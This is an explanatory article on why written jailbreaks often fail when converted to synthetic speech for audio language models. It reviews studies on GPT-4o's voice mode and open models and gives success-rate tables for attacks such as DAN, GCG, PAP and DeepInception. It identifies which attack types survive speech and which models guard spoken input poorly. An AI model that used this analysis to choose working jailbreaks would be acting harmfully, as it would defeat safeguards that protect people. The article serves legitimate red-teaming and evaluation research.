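# Why text jailbreaks transfer poorly to end-to-end audio models when converted to synthetic speech

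## How audio models take in speech, and what it means for a jailbreak to transfer

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request it would normally refuse. People developed jailbreaks mostly in writing because the first language models accepted only text. Many models now accept speech as well, and text-to-speech (TTS) software can easily turn a written jailbreak into a spoken one, but the spoken version often fails. In *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) tested five well-known text jailbreaks and report an average success rate of 42.7% on text models, but only 9.1% when the same words were spoken to models that process the sound itself. In *The Alignment Curse*, however, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that much of the effect survives the change to speech on more recent models. To understand both results, a reader needs to know how a model takes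 in speech and what the percentages count.

### From sound to response

A computer stores speech as a waveform, a list of air-pressure readings. At the common rate of 16,000 readings a second, the question "What time does the last train to Leeds leave?", spoken in three seconds, becomes a list of 48,000 numbers.

A cascaded system first turns that list into text. A speech recogniser transcribes the nine words, a text model answers the transcript, and TTS software may read the answer aloud. The text model gets about ten tokens (words or pieces of words), as if someone had typed the question. The survey *Recent Advances in Speech Language Models* (2024) lists three weaknesses of this design: the conversion loses information, the chain of programs is slow, and errors build up from one stage to the next. Tone of voice, for instance, never reaches the text model. A written jailbreak should still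 transfer easily to a cascaded system. If the recogniser gets the words right, the text model receives the same prompt as before, and there is little reason for it to respond differently.

An end-to-end audio model processes speech without first transcribing it. A typical example is Qwen2-Audio, an 8.2-billion-parameter model from Alibaba used in several jailbreak studies. *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how it takes in sound. Software converts the waveform into a mel-spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy in 128 frequency bands with a new column every 10 milliseconds. The train question fills 300 columns. An encoder then compresses these columns into a shorter series of vectors, or lists of numbers. The developers took this encoder from the speech recogniser Whisper and trained it further. A final step merges neighbouring vectors in pairs, so that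 each covers about 40 milliseconds and the train question becomes about 75 vectors.

Those vectors still have to fit the language model, which represents every text token as a point in a space with a fixed number of dimensions. In most end-to-end models a projection, also known as an adapter, moves the audio vectors into that space. It can be as simple as one linear layer, according to the survey *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025), provided that the encoder's output is not too long. The language model then receives the audio vectors in one row with the vectors of any accompanying text and generates its response token by token. Chu and colleagues write the probability of each token as

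P(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎, Encoder(a)),

where xₜ is the next token, x₍<ₜ₎ stands for the text before it, and a is the audio. Nothing in the expression stands for a transcript. Whatever the model learns about the spoken words, it learns through Encoder(a).

Qwen2-Audio has a continuous encoder, whose vectors can take any real values. A discrete encoder instead produces symbols from a fixed list. An early example is SpeechGPT, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) built on the text model LLaMA. A speech network named HuBERT turns the sound into vectors, and a clustering step replaces each vector with the number of the nearest cluster. The software then deletes immediate repeats, so 17, 17, 17, 402, 402 becomes 17, 402. These numbers join the language model's vocabulary as new units. The model can then process them like text symbols, which *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features?* (2025) gives as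 the attraction of the design. But the entries for the new units start out as random numbers, so unit 402 has no connection with any written word until training on speech creates one.

Both designs allow a mismatch between speech and text inputs that a cascade with a good recogniser avoids. The language model learned from text how to follow instructions and much of what it knows about refusing them. *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (2025) notes that developers often freeze the speech encoder and the language model when joining them. In such a model, behaviour learned from text presumably carries over to speech only to the extent that the adapter's output resembles text. This applies both to refusals and to the weakness that a jailbreak exploits, so we cannot tell from the mismatch alone whether speech makes a model safer.

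Some "end-to-end" models behave more like cascades than others. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compares the answers of three open models, example by example, with those of cascades built on the same language models. When classifying sentences as positive or negative, Ultravox agreed with its cascade at 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while Qwen2-Audio reached only 0.54. When Ultravox and its cascade both misclassified a news item by topic, they chose the same wrong label 96% of the time. These results suggest that jailbreaks would transfer to Ultravox much as they do to a cascade, although Billa tested classification and question answering, not refusals.

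Encoder designs have also changed quickly. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder, trained from scratch to replace Whisper, whose vectors each cover about 80 milliseconds. In *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), each vector covers about 160 milliseconds. The train question would take about 19 vectors in the newer model, not far from the ten tokens it takes as text. Models like these, trained jointly on text, audio and images, are called omni-models. Cascades are still in use. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* gives developers three options: a single model that interprets audio directly, a chained pipeline whose intermediate text they can inspect, and a live speech model that passes reasoning tasks to a separate backend. Users of a voice product usually cannot tell which design it uses, and a result for one design does not carry over to the others.

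### What different jailbreaks depend on

Text jailbreaks differ in what has to arrive intact for them to work.

Some jailbreaks depend on exact characters. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) is the standard example of an optimised-suffix jailbreak, in which a program searches for a string to add to the end of a harmful request. The string is often not readable language, and there is no reason to expect it to keep working if a few characters change.

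Others depend on long context. The In-Context Attack (ICA) places worked examples of harmful questions and answers before the real request. Role-play jailbreaks such as DAN ("Do Anything Now") and DeepInception, which nests one fictional scene in another, also require the model to keep track of a lot of setup. The model has to take in the whole prompt for these attacks to work, though no single word matters much.

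A jailbreak can also depend on layout, which speech has no obvious way to convey. Chen, Yu and colleagues point to ReNeLLM, whose prompts rely heavily on fine-grained layout.

Persuasion depends the least on a prompt's written form. PAP rewrites a harmful request as an ordinary argument for why the model should help, and an argument loses little when someone reads it aloud. This makes PAP a useful test of whether speech itself defeats jailbreaks, because if it does, PAP should fail along with the others.

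Jailbreaks that use ordinary language, such as role play, worked examples and persuasion, are usually called meaning-preserving. This classification is rough, because translating a request into a language that safety training rarely covers is also meaning-preserving but depends on none of the four things above.

### Where the effect can disappear

Between the written prompt and the model's answer there are three places where a jailbreak can lose its force.

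The first is synthesis. Brackets, line breaks, capitals and invented words have no settled pronunciation, so text-to-speech (TTS) software may skip them or guess. A researcher can check for this without the target model by transcribing the recording and comparing the transcript with the original prompt.

The recording is then encoded, and the vectors or units that reach the language model may not capture every word in it. Whisper's encoder, for example, has a fixed window of 30 seconds, which is short for a spoken role play. *Voxtral* (2025), a report on another model with a Whisper-based encoder, describes how the encoder processes a long recording in separate 30-second pieces and the model joins the results. An encoder can also represent words less clearly without cutting any off, for instance when a voice is unlike those in its training data.

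Finally, the language model may receive the content well enough but respond to it differently than it would to text. Its safety training may have covered speech either more or less thoroughly than text. It may also be worse at following complicated spoken instructions.

It matters which of the three is responsible, because better TTS software would undo a loss in synthesis, and a better encoder would undo a loss in encoding, without any change to the model's safety training. Only a difference in the response can count as robustness of the model itself, and only if the model understood the request and refused it.

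### Two comparisons behind one word

A jailbreak's success is usually measured by its attack success rate, the share of requests for which a human or automatic judge rules that the model complied. The transfer gap is the jailbreak's success rate as text minus its success rate as speech, on the same model and measured the same way. The averages of 42.7% and 9.1% differ by 33.6 percentage points, but they pool several models and jailbreaks, so the difference is only a rough guide to the gap for any one jailbreak or model.

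A converted jailbreak is a text jailbreak read aloud by TTS software. Comparing it with the same jailbreak in writing gives the transfer gap. Comparing it with the plain spoken request, which is the harmful question read aloud with no jailbreak around it, shows whether the jailbreak still helps the attacker. Studies often shift from one comparison to the other. The figures below are invented to show how much the two results can differ.

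| Attack success rate (invented figures) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request, written | 5% | 5% |
| Plain request, spoken | 10% | 45% |
| Jailbreak, written | 80% | 80% |
| Jailbreak, converted to speech | 40% | 40% |
| Transfer gap | 40 points | 40 points |
| Converted jailbreak minus plain spoken request | +30 points | −5 points |

The transfer gap is the same on both models. On model A, the converted jailbreak loses half its written success but still makes compliance four times as likely as asking aloud without it. On model B, an attacker does better to ask aloud without the jailbreak, because the model's refusals are weak for speech in general. Reporting only the gap would hide this difference, and reporting only the 40% success rate might suggest that text jailbreaks work rather well on both models.

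The gap between written and spoken success rates can't be larger than the written rate. A jailbreak that succeeds 6% of the time in writing can lose at most six points, even if it never works in speech. A small gap is therefore weak evidence of good transfer unless the jailbreak often works in writing.

### Refusals, misunderstandings and the judge

When a converted jailbreak fails, the model may have recognised a harmful request and declined it. It may also have misheard the request, answered a different question, or described the speaker's voice. An attack success rate counts all of these as failures.

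Older models, at least, may misunderstand a spoken jailbreak in this way. Chu and colleagues trained Qwen2-Audio both to converse and to analyse recordings, with no setting to switch between the two, so the model has to work out from the sound itself which part is a command. It could plausibly treat a long spoken story with a request buried in it as a recording to comment on. More generally, Billa describes the "text understanding gap", other researchers' name for a speech model doing worse on spoken input than its underlying text model does on the same words in writing. This gap has nothing to do with safety. In *JALMBench*, a benchmark of twelve audio models, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found much lower success for speech than for text on two discrete models, SpeechGPT and Spirit LM, which they attributed to the models' poor handling of audio. That does not make such models safe. The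 natural control is to give the model harmless spoken tasks of similar length and complexity. If it fails those too, its failure to comply with a harmful one is not evidence of refusal.

The choice of judge can distort the picture in the opposite direction. A keyword judge searches the response for stock phrases of refusal and counts everything else as a success, including confused or empty answers. StrongREJECT, a stricter method, gives each response a score between 0 and 1 for how specifically and convincingly it complies. Chen, Yu and colleagues applied both to the same responses from five omni-models. Converted ReNeLLM prompts averaged 0.94 by keywords and 0.45 by StrongREJECT. Since the written versions averaged 0.99 and 0.71, the transfer gap is 0.05 by the first measure and 0.26 by the second. Plain requests show the same trouble. By keywords, their success rises from 0.10 in writing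 to 0.26 in speech, as if speech weakened refusals, while StrongREJECT registers hardly any change, from 0.04 to 0.05. Most of the extra "successes" were evidently answers without a refusal phrase and without much harmful content. (A StrongREJECT average is also not strictly a share of requests: 0.45 could come from many half-useful answers or from fewer complete ones.)

Other studies use different judges. Peng and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each response from 1 to 5 and counted 4 or more as success, which agreed closely with human ratings on 180 samples. Chen, Song and colleagues used a classifier built on Llama 2. It is therefore safer to compare success rates within one study than between studies.

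The number of attempts matters as much. In *JALMBench*, PAP counts as successful on a request if any of 40 differently worded versions works, and ICA if any of three does, while DAN gets a single try. Many tries can hide a large loss. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each version of a persuasive prompt works 20% of the time in writing and 10% in speech, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 40 versions works is then 1 − 0.8⁴⁰, or more than 99.9%, in writing and 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or about 98.5%, in speech. Real versions of one request tend to succeed or fail together, so the gap shrinks less in practice, but a best-of-40 rate is still a poor measure of how much less effective a single prompt becomes when spoken.

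## Tests on GPT-4o's voice mode in 2024

The first tests of spoken jailbreaks on a widely used product came soon after OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. That month, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o*, played recordings to the ChatGPT phone app and found that well-known jailbreaks almost never worked when spoken. Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Safety of GPT-4o*, ran a smaller test through the app in June and found that persuasive prompts worked nearly as often in speech as in writing.

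### What the app was running

Both papers almost certainly tested a cascade of separate models, although they present the app's voice mode as GPT-4o processing sound directly. When OpenAI announced the model in *Hello GPT-4o* (2024), it released only text and image input and promised a new voice mode in the following weeks. The existing voice mode was a cascade with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 as its text model. Two days later, the software developer Willison (2024) explained in *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet* that users who selected GPT-4o in the app and tapped the headphone icon were still talking to a cascade. The Decoder's *Creative stories can jailbreak ChatGPT voice, study finds* concluded that Shen and colleagues had probably tested the old voice feature, perhaps with GPT-4o as the text model. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls out advanced Voice Mode* (2024) reported that the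 end-to-end replacement, Advanced Voice Mode, began to reach a small group of subscribers on 30 July.

The first evidence on "GPT-4o's voice mode" therefore very likely comes from a cascaded system. In a cascade, a jailbreak's failure must come from the synthesis, the transcription, the software that manages the conversation, the filters around the model, or the text model's own refusals. It can't come from a mismatch between audio vectors and text tokens.

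OpenAI has since replaced this voice mode twice, first with Advanced Voice Mode and then with GPT-Live, which began rolling out as the default on 8 July 2026. Advanced Voice Mode handled speech within a single model but still took turns with the speaker. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026), GPT-Live listens and speaks at the same time and passes harder questions to a separate model, which at launch was GPT-5.5. Willison (2026) notes that the version it replaced still ran on a GPT-4o-era model. The results below describe the product as it was in May and June 2024.

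### Famous jailbreaks did worse than plain questions

Shen and colleagues chose five questions from each of six categories that OpenAI's usage policy forbids: illegal activity, hate speech, physical harm, fraud, pornography and violation of privacy. They converted the questions to speech with OpenAI's text-to-speech model, tts-1. Developers had no API for voice at the time, so the team played each recording from a laptop about 10 centimetres from a phone in a quiet room. Two of the researchers then labelled each response by hand according to whether it answered the forbidden question.

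GPT-4o's voice mode answered 7 of the 30 questions when they were asked plainly, a success rate of 0.233. Repeating the test in three synthetic voices gave the same rate each time, with the same number of successes in every category. A cascade could easily produce this result because its text model never receives the voice, but an end-to-end model trained on many voices might produce it too.

The team then combined the questions with five jailbreaks that had circulated online and that earlier research had found the most effective against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in text. As speech, these prompts succeeded at an average rate of 0.033, which is 5 of 150 attempts if the team tried each jailbreak once with each question, as the category figures suggest. The rates are uncertain because there were so few questions. The 95% confidence interval is about 12% to 41% for the plain questions and about 1% to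 8% for the jailbreaks, though the second should be somewhat wider because the 150 attempts reuse the same questions and jailbreaks. Still, chance is unlikely to explain why the plain questions succeeded more often than the jailbreaks.

Shen and colleagues did not test their five jailbreaks on GPT-4o as text, so their study cannot show whether converting them to speech made them less effective. The closest text comparison comes from Ying and colleagues, who sent GPT-4o six jailbreak templates from the internet, combined with AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful requests. The templates succeeded 0% of the time, which was worse than sending the requests alone. The two studies may have no templates in common, but if Shen and colleagues' five did as badly in text, converting them to speech could hardly have lowered their success rate. The low spoken rate would then reflect OpenAI's work against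 familiar jailbreaks since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and speech would have played little part.

### Pauses, length and filters

Shen and colleagues suggest several reasons for the failures, including the length of the prompts. The converted jailbreaks averaged 422 words and took an average of 171 seconds to speak at an ordinary pace. Few people speak for that long at once in a phone conversation, though length alone doesn't stop a recogniser from transcribing the words.

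Length does make a second problem worse. A typed prompt arrives complete, but a voice assistant has to work out when the speaker has finished. The researchers found that the natural pauses between sentences could trigger a response too early. In one of their examples, the assistant replied to the opening line of a role play and missed the forbidden question that came later, so the attempt failed without a refusal.

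This kind of error affects long jailbreaks more than plain questions, which are usually a single sentence with no internal pause to misread. If each pause had a hypothetical 5% chance of ending the turn, a jailbreak with 20 pauses before its request would be cut off before the request about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Even a fairly reliable turn detector could therefore make long jailbreaks look much less effective than short questions.

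OpenAI writes that Advanced Voice Mode, like the old cascade, relied on silence to detect turns, so it could mistake a brief pause or background noise for the end of one. GPT-Live instead processes sound continuously and decides many times a second whether to speak or keep listening. If it waits through pauses as well as OpenAI claims, a long spoken jailbreak is more likely to reach the model without being cut off.

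Most of the converted jailbreaks drew a short refusal rather than an early interruption, even when the researchers replaced the forbidden question with a request to add one and one. That request is harmless, so something in the jailbreak itself must have triggered the refusal. Shen and colleagues suspect an undisclosed safeguard that recognises known jailbreaks, which earlier research had also suspected in OpenAI's text products. Ying and colleagues similarly thought pattern recognition was the most likely reason for the zero success rate in their written tests.

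Instead of adding a separate filter, OpenAI may have trained the model itself to refuse these prompts. Or a general classifier for harmful content may have reacted to the jailbreaks' wording, since role-play prompts often spell out the forbidden behaviour they request. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety report for the model, describes a classifier of this sort in the later end-to-end voice mode, where it checks transcripts of both the user's and the assistant's speech. A text filter could therefore flag a spoken jailbreak even when the language model itself worked from sound.

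Shen and colleagues don't report two simple tests that would have helped narrow this down. Typing the same jailbreaks with the same sum would show whether the refusals had anything to do with speech, and rewording a jailbreak while keeping its story would show whether they depended on familiar phrases. Whichever explanation is right, the refusals count against the idea that these jailbreaks failed because speech had garbled them. The system could refuse a harmless sum because of the text around it only if it had received enough of that text to react to it.

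Testing through the app was useful because it measured what a user would have encountered, including the microphone, the turn-taking and any filters, but it also made the result hard to interpret. The paper doesn't report how many failures were refusals and how many were interruptions, so a reader cannot remove the interruptions and recalculate the rate. The researchers also couldn't see which model or filter produced a given refusal. They noticed no updates during their ten days of testing, but a change to a hidden filter might not have been visible from outside.

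### Persuasive prompts lost little

Ying and colleagues compared the same prompts as text and as speech. They drew ten requests from each of the four most common categories in AdvBench and prepared each request in five forms: plain, and rewritten by four jailbreak methods. Two of the methods were GCG and AutoDAN, which uses an evolutionary search to produce readable prompts. The team had optimised the prompts from both against the open model Llama 2 and reused them on GPT-4o. The other two were PAP and the adaptive text-rewriting component of BAP, a jailbreak for models that accept images. The researchers converted all 200 prompts to speech with tts-1, tested them in the app and judged the responses by hand.

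The table adds up the four categories, with 40 requests in each cell.

| Prompt | Successes as text | Successes as speech |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 2 of 40 (5%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |
| GCG | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |
| AutoDAN | 2 of 40 (5%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |
| PAP | 35 of 40 (87.5%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| BAP | 36 of 40 (90%) | 34 of 40 (85%) |

Ying and colleagues write that GCG and AutoDAN prompts that had worked as text failed as audio, mainly because the conversion lost important parts of the optimised text, such as non-alphabetic symbols. This is plausible for GCG, whose strings TTS software has no settled way to pronounce, but less so for AutoDAN, whose prompts are meant to be readable. The observation also rests on three successful prompts out of 80. Even as text, neither method beat the plain request, whose success rate also fell to zero in speech although it had no unusual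 symbols to lose. The results are equally compatible with the attacks losing all their effect in speech and with their having had almost no effect as text.

The figures for PAP and BAP are more informative because both methods usually worked in writing. Together they lost 5 of their 71 successes. Ying and colleagues attribute the loss partly to the manner of a spoken conversation: the assistant sometimes answered "Sure" and asked for more details, where the text model would have given a full answer. Their test allowed only one turn, so this counted as a failure. It is hardly evidence of better defences, since a user could simply have replied. (The paper's discussion gives BAP a written success rate of 100% for illegal activity, falling to 80% in speech. Its table has 80% for both, and the totals above follow the table.)

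There are other reasons to be cautious about a loss of five. The team ran its text tests through the API and its speech tests through the app, which may have had different instructions and filters, so the tests differed in more than the form of the prompt. The team also chose the prompts for the audio test based on its earlier text results, but did not say how. An automatic judge put PAP's written success rate at 62.7% on the full set of requests, compared with 87.5% in the smaller sample. The use of different judges may explain the gap. But if the team favoured prompts that had already worked, a few would probably have failed on a second attempt even in writing, and the table would overstate the loss from speech.

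PAP and BAP use ordinary English, so their survival is consistent with a cascade. However, the jailbreaks in the other study were also in ordinary English, and they failed. One obvious difference is that PAP uses a new argument for each request, which leaves no fixed wording for a filter to match, while the other jailbreaks had been public for some time. This fits the suspected filter well but doesn't prove there was one, because the prompts may also have differed in length, and neither study varied length and familiarity separately.

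### OpenAI's comparison of written and spoken refusals

OpenAI could test the end-to-end model before outside researchers had access to it. For the August 2024 system card, the company converted its existing written safety tests to speech with Voice Engine, its own TTS system. An automatic classifier scored the text of the responses. In the main comparison, it rated 95% of responses to written requests as not unsafe, compared with 93% for spoken requests. The model avoided needless refusals on 81% of harmless written requests and 82% of harmless spoken ones.

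The second pair of figures, for harmless requests, would expose a model that scored well on safety simply by refusing most of what it heard. OpenAI found no sign that speech made GPT-4o more likely to refuse, and concluded that safety training on text had carried over to audio.

An appendix to the card reports a fuller comparison of text and speech on the voice model, with different numbers. The share of safe responses was 0.99 for text and 1.0 for speech, and the share of harmless requests that the model didn't refuse was 0.89 for text and 0.91 for speech. Among the listed high-severity categories, the largest difference was for non-violent illicit requests, where the share of safe responses was 0.97 for text and 1.0 for speech. OpenAI doesn't explain why the two sets of results differ or give sample sizes for either. It is also unclear whether the moderation filter was active during the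 tests.

These tests show only that GPT-4o refused harmful requests about as reliably in speech as in writing. OpenAI doesn't report jailbreaks separately, so we can't tell from the figures whether a prompt that gets past the refusals in writing also works in speech. The scores are also so close to 1 that they leave little room for a difference between speech and writing.

OpenAI also left out some of the prompts that speech would affect most. It expected TTS to lose information from text that relies on symbols or white space, so it avoided such text or rewrote it before conversion. That is reasonable for a product whose users are unlikely to speak in symbols, but it excludes much of what makes optimised suffixes and layout-based jailbreaks distinctive. Testing with clean synthetic speech may also overstate the model's safety, since OpenAI reports anecdotal evidence that background noise,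 echoes, poor recordings and interruptions weakened its safety behaviour. Refusals were, however, consistent across three of the company's own voices and 27 others from speakers in many countries.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the equivalent document for the current voice mode, compares the new model with Advanced Voice Mode on two sets of spoken prompts. The first set comes from real conversations that users had agreed to share. For the second, OpenAI generated difficult requests from its safety policies and converted them to speech. On requests for help with illicit behaviour, the share of safe responses rose from 0.74 to 0.97 in the first set and from 0.63 to 0.97 in the second. OpenAI chose cases that the older model handled badly, or was likely to, so its low scores don't represent its everyday behaviour.

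Results sometimes differed between the synthetic and real prompts. On emotional reliance, which concerns users becoming dependent on the assistant, GPT-Live improved from 0.72 to 0.91 with synthetic prompts but fell from 0.88 to 0.82 with real ones, though the drop was not statistically significant. OpenAI warns that good results on the synthetic set may not carry over to real use, where conversations are longer and users more persistent. The card does not include scores for the same prompts in writing, so it cannot be used to update the 2024 comparison of text and speech.

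## The same prompts as text and as speech on four open models

The tests on ChatGPT could not separate the effect of speech from the effects of hidden filters, interrupted turns and an unknown text model. Chen, Song and colleagues avoided these problems by running open models on their own machine and giving each one the same jailbreaks as text and as speech. Their comparison, published in May 2025 and revised in February 2026, is the source of the average success rates of 42.7% for text and 9.1% for speech. The paper describes 42.7% as the success rate on text models, but the individual results show that it comes from typing the prompts into the same end-to-end models that received them as speech. The 33.6-point difference is therefore a true transfer gap, averaged over three models and five jailbreaks.

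### The design and the results

The tests covered three end-to-end models, Qwen2-Audio, SpeechGPT and Mini-Omni, and one cascade, FunAudioLLM. Qwen2-Audio and Mini-Omni both have continuous encoders. All four models accept typed prompts as well as speech.

The researchers combined 50 AdvBench requests with DeepInception, DAN, ICA, GCG and a translation jailbreak called Multilingual. They converted the prompts to speech with XTTS-v2, a TTS model from the open-source Coqui toolkit. Because the models' answers vary between attempts, the researchers tried each prompt ten times and counted a success if their classifier labeled any of the ten answers compliant.

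| Model | Input | Plain request | GCG | DeepInception | DAN | ICA | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-Omni | Text | 2% | 16% | 12% | 18% | 18% | 2% |
| Mini-Omni | Speech | 18% | 19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Text | 2% | 8% | 86% | 100% | 14% | 100% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Speech | 4% | 19% | 58% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| SpeechGPT | Text | 40% | 40% | 56% | 100% | 70% | 0% |
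| SpeechGPT | Speech | 16% | 35% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FunAudioLLM (cascade) | Text | 10% | 49% | 96% | 98% | 68% | 100% |
| FunAudioLLM (cascade) | Speech | 24% | 15% | 92% | 98% | 96% | 82% |

The whole transfer gap on the end-to-end models comes from the four meaning-preserving jailbreaks, whose average falls from 48% in writing to 5% in speech. GCG has no gap, averaging 21% in writing and 24% in speech. If speech mainly destroyed exact characters, we would expect the opposite pattern.

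The Mini-Omni results are less informative because no jailbreak succeeded more than 18% of the time as text, so speech could not lower the rate by much. The best evidence comes from the six cases in which a meaning-preserving jailbreak worked on more than half of the requests as text, three on Qwen2-Audio and three on SpeechGPT. In five of the six, the spoken version succeeded 4% of the time or less. DAN's success rate fell from 100% to zero on both models.

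The sixth case is DeepInception on Qwen2-Audio, where the success rate fell only from 86% as text to 58% as speech. This was still far better than the plain spoken requests, only 4% of which Qwen2-Audio complied with. The result doesn't fit the statement by Chen, Song and colleagues that every jailbreak except GCG did significantly worse on end-to-end models than the plain spoken request. Their statement fits the other meaning-preserving results, although on Qwen2-Audio the shortfall is only one or two requests out of 50. So a long fictional setup can still work as speech, even on a model from 2024. This may be because DeepInception's recordings were the shortest of the four meaning-preserving jailbreaks.

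Counting the best of ten tries makes the sizes of these gaps hard to interpret, as with PAP's best-of-40 rate in *JALMBench*. If attempts are independent, a jailbreak that works 40% of the time will succeed at least once in ten tries on more than 99% of requests, so the drop from 100% to zero could be much smaller with one try per prompt. The repetition does make the zeros more convincing, because Qwen2-Audio did not comply with DAN in any of 500 spoken attempts.

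Every other figure in the table is an even percentage, as any share of 50 requests has to be, but five of the eight GCG figures are odd. The team must have used a different number of GCG prompts or averaged the results differently. The paper doesn't explain this, so small differences between GCG and the other columns may not be meaningful.

### What the cascade rules out

On FunAudioLLM, a spoken jailbreak can work only if the speech recogniser recovers most of the prompt. The four meaning-preserving jailbreaks succeeded on average 90.5% of the time as text and 92% as speech, so most of their words survived synthesis. From text to speech, Multilingual's success rate fell by 18 points and ICA's rose by 28.

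These four jailbreaks don't depend on which model they target, so the end-to-end models presumably received the same recordings as the cascade. If so, loss in synthesis can't explain why DAN worked on 98% of requests when spoken to FunAudioLLM and on none when spoken to Qwen2-Audio. The jailbreak must then have failed later, either when Qwen2-Audio's encoder processed the recording or when its language model responded to the result.

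GCG behaved differently on the cascade, where its success rate fell from 49% as text to 15% as speech. Plain spoken requests succeeded 24% of the time, so adding the optimised string made a spoken request less likely to succeed. Chen, Song and colleagues attribute this to punctuation and invented words that are lost in TTS and transcription. Their results support this explanation for GCG on a cascade, but not for DAN or ICA on an end-to-end model.

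Well-known jailbreaks almost never worked on ChatGPT's old voice mode, which was probably a cascade like FunAudioLLM. The DAN jailbreak worked on FunAudioLLM's text model even in writing, so the difference between the two systems probably comes from their text models.

The obvious weakness of FunAudioLLM as a control is that its language model differs from the ones in Qwen2-Audio, Mini-Omni and SpeechGPT. Billa avoided this problem by matching the language models. The equivalent here would be to transcribe each recording and type the transcript into Qwen2-Audio. That test is missing, but the written results partly make up for it. Qwen2-Audio complied with all 50 requests when they came with DAN in writing, so its language model was clearly susceptible to the words. The transcripts would fail completely only if that model were very sensitive to small transcription errors, and FunAudioLLM's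 text model wasn't.

### Lost requests or refused requests

On two of the models, spoken jailbreaks succeeded less often than the plain spoken requests. Mini-Omni complied with 9 of the 50 plain requests and SpeechGPT with 8, but neither complied with any of them when they were placed inside the DAN or ICA jailbreak. If the models had only ignored the jailbreak, the success rate should have been about the same as for the plain requests. Either the longer prompt kept the models from recognizing the request, or it made them more likely to refuse.

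Chen, Song and colleagues think the recordings were too long for the models to handle. In one case they give, Qwen2-Audio heard an ICA prompt consisting of one worked example and then the real request. The model ignored the request and answered the harmful question from the worked example. This counts as a failed attack because the attacker didn't get an answer to the request, but the model did not refuse, and its answer was still harmful.

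One example can't show how often this happened. The paper doesn't divide the failures into refusals, answers to the wrong question and nonsense, so the zeros in the table could come from any mixture of the three.

There is good reason to suspect that the models often didn't follow what they heard. *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested voice assistants on ordinary questions in both text and speech, including science questions with four possible answers, where guessing would score 25%. On the science questions, Mini-Omni scored 31% in text and 27% in speech, while Qwen2-Audio fell from 68% to 49%. A cascade of Whisper and Llama 3.1 scored 82% on the spoken versions. These recordings lasted 19 seconds on average, and the benchmark excluded anything over 30 seconds because some of the assistants could not process it. The spoken DAN prompts were about three times as long, at almost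 a minute. A model that can barely answer a 19-second question is unlikely to follow a role play of that length and find the request inside it.

### Plain requests were often less well guarded in speech

Plain requests succeeded more often as speech than as text on three of the four models. The rate rose from 2% to 18% on Mini-Omni, from 2% to 4% on Qwen2-Audio and from 10% to 24% on FunAudioLLM. Better protection of speech input therefore seems unlikely to explain the low success of converted jailbreaks.

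With 50 requests, some of these increases are more convincing than others. Mini-Omni's rise from 1 success to 9 is the clearest. FunAudioLLM's rise from 5 to 12 is suggestive but could be partly due to chance, and Qwen2-Audio's increase is a single request. None of the three results supports the idea that speech was better protected than text.

Chen, Song and colleagues suggest that the models' safety training covered text but not audio. This is plausible for Mini-Omni but can't apply to FunAudioLLM, a cascade whose text model never receives audio. For FunAudioLLM, they propose that noise from synthesis and transcription disrupted the text model's refusals. If so, similar noise might explain part of the increase on the end-to-end models without assuming a gap in their safety training.

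SpeechGPT is the exception, as plain requests succeeded 40% of the time in text but only 16% in speech. The paper attributes this drop to a mismatch between the TTS recordings and the way SpeechGPT divides sound into tokens, but does not test this directly. Other researchers have found that SpeechGPT handles audio poorly in general, so the simplest explanation is that it often failed to understand the spoken requests, which makes the drop weak evidence of better protection.

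*VoiceBench* ran a larger test of these plain requests, using all 520 from AdvBench. It converted them to speech with Google's TTS software and counted refusals by keyword. Mini-Omni refused 86% of the written requests but 37% of the spoken ones. Qwen2-Audio refused 97% in both forms. The small increase that Chen, Song and colleagues measured on Qwen2-Audio was therefore probably due to chance, while the weakness in Mini-Omni appears in both studies.

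*VoiceBench* also compares two systems built on the same language model. LLaMA-Omni, an end-to-end model, and the Whisper cascade both use the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and both take their speech encoder from the same version of Whisper. Each refused more than 96% of the requests as text, but when the requests were spoken, the cascade refused 98% and LLaMA-Omni refused 11%. The refusals that Llama 3.1 learned from text did not carry over to LLaMA-Omni's audio input, although its developers' further training of the language model could also have contributed.

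Mini-Omni failed to refuse 63% of the spoken requests in *VoiceBench*, yet it complied with only 18% in the other study, even with ten tries at each. The two studies used different requests and different judges, but many of Mini-Omni's answers were probably too poor to help anyone. A model can therefore be weak at both refusing requests and understanding them, which would also explain why short spoken requests in the table sometimes succeed while long spoken jailbreaks almost never do.

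### How far the result reaches

The three end-to-end models are early ones, SpeechGPT from 2023 and the other two from 2024, and Mini-Omni is built on a language model with only half a billion parameters. Newer models understand speech much better. *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) gives scores on a spoken version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Qwen2-Audio scored 33.2% and its successor, Qwen2.5-Omni, scored 65.6%, close to the 69.3% that the text model Qwen2-7B scored on the written questions. If Qwen2-Audio failed to comply with spoken jailbreaks because it could not understand them, there is no reason to expect the same protection from Qwen2.5-Omni.

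Chen, Song and colleagues also used only one TTS system. The cascade shows that a recogniser could understand its speech, but an end-to-end model might respond differently to another voice or to a human speaker. *VoiceBench* found that its models ranked similarly with speech from different TTS systems, so the choice of software is less likely to have decided the result. But that finding concerns short requests and may not hold for long jailbreaks.

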